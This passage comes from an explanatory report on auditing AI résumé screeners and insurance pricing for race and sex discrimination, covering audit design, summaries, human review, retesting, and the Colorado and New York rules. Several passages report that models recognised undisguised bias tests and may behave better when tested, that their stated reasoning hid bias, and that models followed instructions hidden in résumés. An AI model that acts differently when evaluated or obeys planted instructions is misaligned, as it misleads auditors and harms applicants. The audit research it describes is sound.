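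This result depended heavily on which names were used. The White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, a ratio chosen to match the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names did better in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. The second comparison better separates the effect of race from the effect of how common a name is. But real Black applicants tend to have rarer names, so a model that penalises rare names could still harm them.

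*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications. The models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. These differences changed the chance of being hired by one or two percentage points.

Gao and colleagues then compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no detectable gap. Two of the nine gaps were no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. Most of the later models that the researchers tested for sex bias favoured women:

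| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None detected | None detected |

The researchers suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave well, pushed them past neutrality and then back towards it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and one older model is weak evidence for a trend across generations. A reversed gap is still a problem because Title VII protects White and male applicants too.

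These models had little information about the job beyond the employer, title and location. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding more context can change the results. Their models showed little bias in simple tests when the instructions warned against discrimination. The researchers then kept the warnings but added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' explanations of their reasoning sounded neutral and gave no sign of the bias.

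The wording of the advertisement can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models, stating each candidate's race or sex outright. The models scored women lower for jobs whose titles and descriptions stressed competition and dominance. They scored non-White candidates lower when an advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". These results may not hold for larger models or for applications that signal race or sex through names, but they are a good reason to test with the employer's own advertisements.

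Two audits from November 2026 reached different conclusions about names. In one, Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant overall difference in any of four models. Some individual differences were striking, such as one model giving "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé. But they picked these cases out afterwards from a very large number of comparisons, and some differed in the opposite direction, so they are weak evidence of caste bias. A tester can judge such cases better by submitting some résumés twice unchanged to see how much the scores vary.

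Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. However, the male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". A smaller experiment tested this wording separately from names, titles and pronouns. Male names, titles and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The "male" wording raised it in every case. So a tester who changes the name and the wording together can't attribute the result to the name. A model that shortlists men and women equally may also suggest different pay for them.

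### When the test itself creates or hides a gap

Audits can disagree even about the same model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* notes that one earlier audit found extensive racial and gender bias in a version of ChatGPT 3.5, while another found none in the same version. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the best investigation of why audits disagree.

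An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, which rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applications. In the main experiment, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, for each domain and format. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

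A result like this could mean that the models are fair or that the test is too weak to detect bias. The researchers used several checks to tell these apart.

First, they added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. The estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, but too uncertain to rule out zero. This showed that the analysis worked and roughly how small a disparity it could reliably find, which was not small enough to settle the original dispute.

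Equivalence bounds deal with that problem more directly. The tester decides in advance what size of gap would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a gap that large. The charity study's largest ranking penalty was 0.067 of a place. Vohra and Ravikiran's first hiring sample could rule out only penalties larger than 0.174. They added 12,000 ranked applications, which lowered the limit to 0.052, so a penalty as large as the charity study's was unlikely. They admit deciding to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. They could not rule out a penalty as large as the charity study's in lending or triage.

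An employer can apply the same idea to shortlisting. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the estimated Black–White gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out a gap much larger than half a point. If an employer had decided beforehand that a one-point gap would matter, this would be useful evidence that the average gap was acceptably small, whereas a statistically insignificant result alone would not.

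The third check was to disguise the test, because four copies of one résumé under four names look like a test of bias. When given these undisguised copies, the models ranked all four the same every time. When the researchers asked in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the equal ranks are weak evidence of how it would treat real applicants.

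In the disguised version, the four résumés differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single request looked like a test, but averaging over many requests still revealed any effect of race. In open-ended answers, the models labeled only 2% of these requests as fairness tests. When a multiple-choice question listed a fairness test as an option, they chose it 70% of the time. But they also chose it 74% of the time for a placebo version with no racial comparison, so listing the option probably prompted the choice.

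It is still unclear whether the models gave ties because they recognised the test. They also tied every set of résumés that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties. Recognition seems less of a problem when the model sees one résumé at a time, as in Gao and colleagues' study. The models' output almost never described a single-résumé request as a fairness test.

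The order of the résumés mattered about as much as race or sex. Being listed first raised a résumé by 0.094 standard deviations in the disguised rankings, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data can't show for certain which was larger. The direction also varies between models. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested overwhelmingly chose the first résumé when they had to pick one of two, while all four that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the second. In two of those four, the weaker résumé was more likely to win if it came second. A tester who always lists the White-named candidate first could mistake an order effect for racial bias, so testers should run each pair in both orders.

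Forcing a model to choose between matched applications can create a convincing false alarm. When Chen and Xiao did not allow ties, they found an apparent impact ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the disparity disappeared. But allowing ties is unrealistic if an employer's software must rank every applicant. In that case, the tester should require a ranking too and average the results over different positions. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't test forced rankings, so their results can't rule out bias in them.

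A tester should always confirm that every group received the same résumés, including in any subset analysed separately, because even careful researchers can make matching errors. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra checks, new wording seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

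These findings weaken many published claims of bias, but they don't show that hiring models are fair. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 base résumés for each domain and very short instructions, and Karvonen and Marks's models also looked unbiased under those conditions. Using a much larger set of jobs, Gao and colleagues found small gaps in several recent models. An employer should test the complete system it plans to use, with its real instructions, job descriptions and cutoff, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

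The choice of measure can also change the result. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by authors mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine measures to a résumé-ranking system. Changes in average scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits the authors set, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral résumés, which shows how easily a long list of measures can produce false alarms. For most employers, the best main measure is whether changing the name moves an applicant across the cutoff, because the cutoff determines who gets an interview.

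### What identical résumés leave out

A matched-pair test would probably have found nothing wrong with Duke Power's diploma requirement. A Black worker and a white worker with identical records would either both have a diploma or both lack one, so the rule would treat them the same. Matching the workers' qualifications would have removed the difference that caused the disparity.

The same applies to software. In the call-centre example, a tester who changes only the name leaves the commute the same, so the tester can't detect that the model rejects more Black applicants because they live further away. A résumé screener can therefore pass a name-swap test perfectly and still have a large disparate impact. To find that impact, the employer has to compare racial groups' selection rates among real applicants.

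Real résumés also differ in their language. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men used words such as "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with who got hired. Removing names may not hide a person's background. Chen and Xiao left names out of their résumés and varied only a short section on activities and interests. The models still identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time, though this had almost no effect on the scores they gave.

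A tester can vary some of these other signals. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black or mostly White colleges, and this was enough to produce racial bias in some models. The result for one signal may not hold for another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in different ways. A college may also signal prestige or location, so it is harder to attribute the difference to race alone.

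The two kinds of test are most useful together. If real selection rates differ but changing names has no effect, the employer should look for proxies, biased training records and requirements that one group meets less often. It should also check how recruiters use the model's output, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. If changing the name alters decisions, the employer has a problem even when overall selection rates are equal. The model is treating equally qualified people differently because of a signal of race or sex, which is much closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact.

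## Testing the whole process: summaries, human reviewers and AI agents

A hiring model that passes every test when tested alone can still be part of a process that treats groups unequally. The model receives only what earlier software sends it, and a person may then misuse its output.

Suppose a woman applies to run a warehouse. An AI agent (software that carries out several steps of a task by itself) opens her résumé and copies her jobs, dates and skills into a database. The résumé has two columns, and the agent misses a job in the narrower one. A second model writes a short summary describing her as able to support a team, although she has led one. A third model gives the summary 58 points out of 100, below the employer's cutoff of 60. The recruiter looks only at applicants above the cutoff, so he never opens her file. The scoring model might have given a man with the same summary the same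 score, in which case a test of that model alone would find nothing wrong.

To find the step that failed, the employer needs a record of what went into each one and what came out:

| Step | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent extracts the facts | It misses jobs, foreign qualifications or career breaks more often for one group | The original file and the extracted facts |
| Model writes a summary | It describes the same experience more weakly | The summary, the model version and the prompt (the instructions given to the model) |
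| Model scores the applicant | It favours certain names, writing styles or list positions | The score, cutoff, model version, prompt and order of applicants |
| Recruiter decides | They follow a biased recommendation or add a bias of their own | What the recruiter saw and opened, the decision and any exception to the rules |

A tester can send matched applications through the whole chain, compare the final decisions and use the records to find the step where their results first differed. The tester also needs to check the extraction step on real résumés, because invented ones tend to be tidy. This can be done by counting the errors in a random sample from each group. Applicants can hide instructions to the model in a résumé, and Roy and colleagues found that several models often followed them when the system had no protection.

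### What a summary can change

The best evidence on summaries comes from Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four fairly small models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of four racial groups. The first three sentences of a summary reported the applicant's experience, and the fourth judged how well it suited the job. The researchers told the models to leave out names and gendered pronouns, and the models almost always did.

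The factual sentences barely changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but it sometimes changed a lot, especially in the three models with openly available weights. For one chief executive job, a model's summary of a résumé with an Asian woman's name included "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black man's name, the summary included "staff management", which sounds more like something the applicant had already done.

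Two models then scored the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated how often a change of name would move an applicant across a cutoff of six. If k of the eight versions reach the cutoff, then k × (8 − k) of the 28 possible pairs of names get different decisions. For example, if six versions reach it, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, or 43%. The averages depended on what the scoring model had read:

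| Material scored | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Most of the problem came from leaving out the facts, so an employer that uses summaries should pass the factual part to the next step. Even with the facts included, some of the problem remains. Among the applications whose fourth sentence varied most, scores based on the whole summary differed by two points or more in 15% of cases, compared with 7% for scores based on the original résumé.

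These changes did not consistently hurt any one group. Some groups scored systematically higher than others when the models were given the original résumés, but this pattern almost vanished when the models were given only the fourth sentence. A comparison of selection rates would therefore not reveal this instability, and a disparate-impact claim would probably fail, even though such unstable scoring is a poor way to choose employees.

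Much of the instability was not specific to names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed a summary's wording unusually much, generating the summary again with the same name did too. This weakens the case for calling the instability racial bias, but it also means employers can check for it by generating each summary twice and sending the application to a person if the two versions differ a lot. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would catch about three-quarters of the high-risk cases. The check requires no information about anyone's race.

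### Scores, formats and writing tools

A step may pass a test in one output format and fail in another. Most audits ask the model for a written answer, but an AI agent often sends its decision to other software as a structured command. Vohra and Ravikiran tested both formats for hiring decisions and found no significant racial gap in either, but their results for structured commands were too uncertain to rule out a gap of four percentage points.

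Different outputs about the same applicant also need separate tests. The models that Keita and colleagues tested gave men higher salary estimates, but the jobs they recommended for men were only slightly more likely to be in management. The models' written recommendations used more words about warmth and fewer about initiative for women, mostly repeating words the researchers had put in the résumés.

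Applicants increasingly use language models to write their applications, and this can affect their scores. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Most of the models preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

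The effect seems smaller when everyone uses AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters and nine of them score the results. In the worst combination of writing tools, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones. Letters from small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst. The preferences shrank considerably when the scoring models received a CV as well as the letter. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the most sensitive to the applicant's choice of tool to the least, so testing it on letters alone would have been misleading.

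Neither study compared demographic groups, and any disparate impact depends on which groups use which tools. Suppose the shortlisting rate is 20% for people who write their own résumés and 28% for people who use the employer's model. If half the younger applicants and a quarter of the older ones use that model, their shortlisting rates are 24% and 22%, an impact ratio of 0.92. That would pass the four-fifths rule, but the difference could add to disparities from other steps. A name-swap test can't detect this difference, because both copies of the résumé have the same writing style.

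### Whether a human reviewer corrects the bias

Employers often describe a recruiter's review as the safeguard against a biased model. This arrangement, usually called a "human in the loop", lets a person change the system's decision before it takes effect. It works only if reviewers notice bad recommendations and reject them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Choosing three of the four qualified candidates therefore meant favouring one group by two to one. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the level of bias.

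Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the other candidates. When the recommendations were biased, participants followed them closely. For high-status jobs, a moderately biased AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others.

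Distrust of the AI gave limited protection. Among participants who said its recommendations were unimportant, extreme bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favoring White candidates for high-status jobs, changed choices by only 4% on average. When the bias went against the stereotypes, their choices changed by 49%. This matters for New York City's audit law, which depends partly on how much weight an employer gives a tool. An employer may sincerely but wrongly believe that its recruiters treat a score as a minor factor.

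The experiment probably overstates how much recruiters would defer to AI in ordinary work. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and because the main candidates were equally good, following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. Some participants were also careless. The unqualified candidate was chosen in 15% of the original rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds. But experience may not help real recruiters notice bias. If the AI recommends two White candidates out of four good ones, a recruiter can't tell from that list alone that it is biased, because the pattern appears only across many lists.

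Experienced professionals did little better in a European study. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, reported that they largely ignored the advice, unlike the participants in the American experiment. The EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the reviewers' own prejudices. Reviewers may therefore fail by trusting a biased system or by overriding a fair one.

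One remedy is to make reviewers think about bias before they assess candidates. In the American experiment, participants who began with a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who defied the stereotypes about 13% more often. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for expensive training.

### When review does help

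Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have corrected some of their software's bias. They search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each method, they divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men:

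| Who chose | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used them, then searched further | 0.85 |

The last two figures are hard to compare, because recruiters decided when to use the software and may have skipped it for certain kinds of jobs. The ratios also use the whole CV database, not just people qualified for each vacancy. It is better to compare only vacancies where recruiters used the recommendations. For those vacancies, the software's top choices had a ratio of 0.71, and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Some of that improvement came from choosing among the recommendations, but more came from searching beyond them. The more balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies, although Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

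These recruiters worked under better conditions than the American participants. They could look for people the software had missed, which a recruiter who sees only the applicants above a cutoff can't do. They also viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy, and Jobindex hid names, photos and sex. Kaya and Bogers did not test which of these conditions mattered, but an employer could reasonably copy all of them.

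An employer should therefore measure what its own reviewers do. It can hide the score from recruiters for a random sample of applications and compare their decisions with those on the rest. If the gap between groups is larger when recruiters see the score, the score is making their decisions more unequal. The employer should also compare how often recruiters overturn rejections for each group. If they almost never overturn any, the review is probably a formality.

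### What to log and when to retest

Roy and colleagues recommend that an employer retest whenever any part of its configuration changes, including the model, prompt, output format, screening rules and permissions. They compared four models' scores out of 100 with the same models' yes-or-no decisions, and found that the cutoff that best matched those decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that changed models but kept a cutoff of 60 could therefore start rejecting many more applicants, which can widen the gap between groups.

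The employer should log the exact configuration used for every decision and record exceptions separately from evidence. If a manager waives the degree requirement for an applicant, the log should show the waiver rather than list the applicant as having a degree. A tester can then check whether managers grant exceptions more often to one group. The employer should store group membership separately, where recruiters can't see it. If several vendors supply the steps, the employer needs records from each, whoever is legally responsible for the result.

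Before each change, the employer should run a fixed set of matched applications through the old and new versions and compare the decisions. It should also repeat the test on a schedule, because a vendor may update a model without telling its customers. Even when the software stays the same, the employer should check real outcomes regularly. Jobindex never retrained its model during the study, yet the ratio for its top recommendations rose slowly, perhaps because the people in the database had changed.

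Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If an employer tests a fair system every month at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant gap within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With 12 tests, the significance level for each is about 0.42%, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 2.87. If the employer compares four groups with the most-selected group each month, it makes 48 comparisons a year and needs a threshold of about 3.3.

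Real problems take longer to detect with a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, where the software advanced 30% of group A and 23% of group B, z was 2.4, which would no longer trigger an alarm. But the tester can combine each month's applicants with those from previous months and keep the same threshold. If the second month looked like the first, the combined z would be 3.4, enough for an alarm. The tester should start a new total whenever the configuration changes, so that results from an old model don't hide a problem in the new one.

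How often an employer should test depends mainly on how many applicants it has. It needs roughly 2,300 to have an 80% chance of detecting that seven-point gap at the 2.87 threshold. Monthly testing is sensible for an employer that receives 1,000 applicants a month. An employer that receives 100 a month would need almost two years of data, so it should test real outcomes once or twice a year and rely more on matched applications in between.

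Very large employers should also set a minimum gap that requires action, since even tiny gaps in their data will pass the alarm threshold. A result between 1.96 and the alarm threshold is still a reason to check the logs, especially if the same group does worse several months in a row.

The employer should test the alarm before relying on it, by planting disparities in a copy of its log as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their data. It can change some of one group's acceptances to rejections, run the monthly test, and repeat with more changes until the alarm goes off. If the alarm goes off only when the gap reaches 15 percentage points, months without an alarm are only weak evidence against smaller gaps.

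## Testing insurance prices

Insurance law does not generally require an insurer to charge everyone, or every group, the same price. A driver with three recent crashes usually pays more than one with none. In the United States, the states regulate most insurance and usually prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Regulators have traditionally read the last term as a ban on price differences that expected costs do not justify.

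### Two views of a fair price

Actuaries, who estimate insurers' costs, generally call a price fair if it matches the customer's expected claims and expenses, a standard usually known as actuarial fairness. Suppose a careful driver costs an insurer $400 a year and a careless one $800. If both pay $600, the careful driver subsidises the careless one and can save money by moving to a competitor that charges $400. The first insurer is left with mostly careless drivers, who cost $800 but pay $600, so it must raise its prices or lose money. Economists call this adverse selection.

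Cost-based prices also give people a reason to drive less or replace old wiring. Banning an accurate input can hurt members of the group the ban was meant to help. If insurers could not use mileage, a Black customer who rarely drives would pay more to cover people of every race who drive a lot.

Civil rights advocates can accept those cost estimates and still object to the prices. People in a segregated neighbourhood may have more claims because its roads are dangerous and many of the drivers who hit them have no insurance. A careful driver who lives there caused neither problem but often has to pay the higher price, because most places require car insurance.

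The US Supreme Court took a similar view of sex in *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's water and power department took larger pension contributions from women's pay because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistics but held that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. The ruling covers employers, not insurers that sell to the public.

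The two sides disagree mainly about who should pay for a risk that the customer didn't choose. Testing can't settle that, but it can show whether prices follow costs, and whether an input predicts claims in its own right or partly because it reveals which group a customer belongs to.

### The Test-Achats ruling

The European Union has rejected actuarial fairness as a justification for charging men and women different prices. A 2004 directive banned such differences but let member states keep them where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged Belgium's use of this exemption. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck the exemption down because it had no end date and could have allowed unequal treatment to continue indefinitely, against the directive's purpose. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to charge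 men and women the same under new contracts if they are otherwise alike.

The Court did not find that sex was a poor predictor of claims. Young women had paid less for car insurance because they cost less to insure, and they lost that lower price.

Insurers may still use inputs that correlate with sex. Under the European Commission's guidance, for example, an insurer can price by engine size even if men drive most of the powerful cars. An input that insurers start to rely on only after the ban is harder to defend. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, studied British car insurance quotes from before and after the ruling. He found signs that prices for young drivers had shifted against those in mostly male occupations.

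### Three prices for the same customer

The actuaries Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich developed a way to separate an input's own effect from what it reveals about group membership. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out the three prices they compare. Let x be the permitted inputs, d the protected group, and μ(x, d) the expected cost of a customer with those inputs in that group.

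- Best-estimate price = μ(x, d)
- Unaware price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over the groups
- Discrimination-free price = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d), summed over the groups

The best-estimate price is the most accurate, but it uses the customer's group directly. An insurer gets the unaware price by leaving the group out of its data. That price still depends on which group the customer probably belongs to, because the formula includes P(d | x), the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to group d. For the discrimination-free price, the insurer uses the same group weights, P*(d), for everybody. The simplest weights are each group's share of all customers.

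Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and smoking is the only permitted input. Half of them smoke. Group B makes up half of all customers, but 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. The expected yearly costs are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | $200 (100 people) | $300 (400 people) |
| Non-smokers | $100 (400 people) | $150 (100 people) |

The unaware price for smokers is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 300, or $280. For non-smokers it is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150, or $110. Weighting both groups equally gives discrimination-free prices of $250 for smokers and $125 for non-smokers.

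Smoking adds $100 to the cost of a member of A and $150 to the cost of a member of B, an average of $125. The discrimination-free price is also $125 higher for smokers than for non-smokers, but the unaware price is $170 higher. The extra $45 arises because smokers are more likely to belong to group B, which makes smoking partly a proxy for group.

However, the discrimination-free prices don't bring in enough money. They average only $187.50, while the average customer costs the insurer $195, which the unaware prices cover. The insurer would lose $7.50 per customer, or $7,500 in total.

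The insurer could add $7.50 to every price, or raise every price by 4%, to $260 and $130. *A multi-task network approach* notes that an insurer can also choose different weights to make the total correct. In this example, a weight of 0.6 for group B also gives $260 and $130.

| Pricing method | Smokers pay | Non-smokers pay | Average for A | Average for B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
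| Best estimate | $200 (A), $300 (B) | $100 (A), $150 (B) | $120 | $270 | $195 |
| Unaware | $280 | $110 | $144 | $246 | $195 |
| Discrimination-free | $250 | $125 | $150 | $225 | $187.50 |
| Discrimination-free, raised 4% | $260 | $130 | $156 | $234 | $195 |

### Which group the unaware price wrongs

Each side can find support in this table. Under unaware pricing, group B pays an average of $12 more than under the corrected discrimination-free prices, because smoking is a proxy for group membership. Yet B pays $24 less than its members cost to insure, while A pays $24 more. An actuary could fairly say that A already subsidises B and that the correction increases the subsidy.

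This complicates the advice to test insurance prices for calibration. Among the smokers who pay $280, those in A cost the insurer $200 and those in B cost $300, so the unaware price is badly calibrated. Only the best-estimate price, which charges people according to their group, passes. A calibration test is still useful for finding a group that pays more than it costs. But an insurer that ignores group can't pass it perfectly if similar customers from different groups have different costs.

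Competition makes it hard for a single insurer to charge discrimination-free prices. If one insurer charges smokers $260 and non-smokers $130 while a rival charges the unaware prices of $280 and $110, non-smokers will move to the rival. The first insurer will be left with smokers, who pay $260 but cost an average of $280. A rule requiring discrimination-free prices would therefore work much better if it applied to every insurer in the market.

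The method also does not make the groups' average prices equal. If smokers cost $250 and non-smokers $125 in both groups, all three prices would be the same, but B would still pay an average of $225 and A $150, because more of B's members smoke. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) finds no indirect discrimination in a similar case, where the best-estimate and unaware prices are the same. The method will not satisfy someone who thinks the input itself is unjust, as many people think credit scores are.

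*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative price, adjusted so that it is no longer sensitive to the protected characteristic. In a simulated example with men and women, this price rises faster with risky behaviour, and for the riskiest customers it exceeds even the best estimate for men. That price would be hard to justify to a woman whose expected costs are lower than a man's.

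To calculate a discrimination-free price, the insurer must know which group some of its customers belong to. It builds a cost model that includes the group, predicts each customer's cost once as a member of group A and once as a member of group B, and averages the predictions using the same weights for everyone. *A multi-task network approach* needs group membership for only some of the customers whose data train the model. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses group data altered to protect privacy. Neither method helps much if a group has almost no members with certain inputs. For example, if only three members of group A smoked, the estimated cost of a smoker in that group would be very unreliable.

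### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado has gone further than any other US state in trying to turn these ideas into a compulsory test. It passed SB 21-169 in 2021, separately from its general AI law. The statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, in the Colorado Revised Statutes, covers data such as credit scores, shopping habits, education and home ownership, and the models that use them.

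Using such data is unfair discrimination if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. The third condition preserves a version of the actuarial defence, but the legislature didn't define how much correlation is reasonable.

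The statute applies to marketing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), pricing and claims. It doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race. Material that insurers give the regulator is confidential and can't be used as evidence in private lawsuits. An insurer covered by the statute therefore has less reason than an employer to fear its own test results, although the regulator can still use them in cases it brings.

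Colorado's Division of Insurance issued detailed governance rules for life insurers in November 2023. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended them to car insurance and health plans from 15 October 2025. Insurers that use external data must have board oversight, handle customers' complaints, keep an inventory of their data and models, and monitor how the models perform. They remain responsible even when a vendor supplies the model. Car insurers must treat the data that devices record about how people drive (telematics) as external data. Car and health insurers had to submit their first yearly compliance reports by 1 July 2026.

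These rules require insurers to document and fix any unfair discrimination by race they find through "quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". An earlier draft of the amendments would also have required a documented evaluation of external data for bias, but Debevoise reports that the Division removed that requirement from the final version.

### Colorado's draft test, step by step

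In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a testing method for life insurers in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. An insurer would first use BIFSG to estimate the race of everyone who had applied since the insurer began using external data. It would then compare Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific Islander applicants with White applicants using regression, a statistical method that holds other factors constant.

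| | Approvals | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of cover |
| Type of regression | Logistic, for yes-or-no outcomes | Linear, for amounts |
| Permitted controls | Policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use | The same |
| Statistical threshold | p-value below 0.05 | The same |
| Size threshold | A gap of at least 5 percentage points | At least 5% above the average for all policies |

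An insurer whose results crossed both thresholds would have to find out which inputs were responsible. It would run a regression with all its external data and traditional factors, then run it again with estimated race added. If the coefficient of any external input changed, the Division would treat that input, and any model using it, as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to fix the problem immediately and show that the fix had worked. It would repeat all of the testing every year.

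The first stage is a reasonable screening test, but its thresholds can miss large gaps. If an insurer approves 95% of White applicants and 90.1% of Black applicants, the gap is below 5 points even though the insurer rejects Black applicants almost twice as often. For premiums, suppose half the customers are White and pay $2.00 per $1,000, while the other half are Black and pay $2.20. Black customers pay 10% more than White customers but only 4.8% more than the overall average of $2.10, so no further testing follows.

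The second stage has a more serious flaw. If the unaware prices in the earlier example were based entirely on a credit category instead of smoking, a regression of premiums on that category would give a coefficient of $170. Adding race to the regression would not change the coefficient, because the category already explains the whole premium, so the test would miss the proxy.

A regression of claims costs would reveal it, because the coefficient falls from $170 to $125 when the tester adds race. The draft could also produce false alarms, because it sets no minimum size for a change in a coefficient. Real pricing formulas rarely match a simple regression exactly, so small changes are almost certain even when an input is harmless.

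Insurers also fairly object that the draft includes no comparison of premiums with actual deaths or claims. Under the statute, a disparity is unfair only if it exceeds what costs reasonably explain.

Colorado had not adopted the draft by September 2025, when Debevoise reported that the Division had not published an update to it in two years. Debevoise thought the new references to quantitative testing might mean more rules were coming. Insurers in Colorado therefore had to govern their models as if a test existed, without knowing what the test would be.

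### New York's circular

New York took a more flexible approach. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which explains how the department applies existing law to AI and external data in underwriting and pricing. An insurer should first check whether a system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. If it does, the insurer must look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If the insurer finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its business needs.

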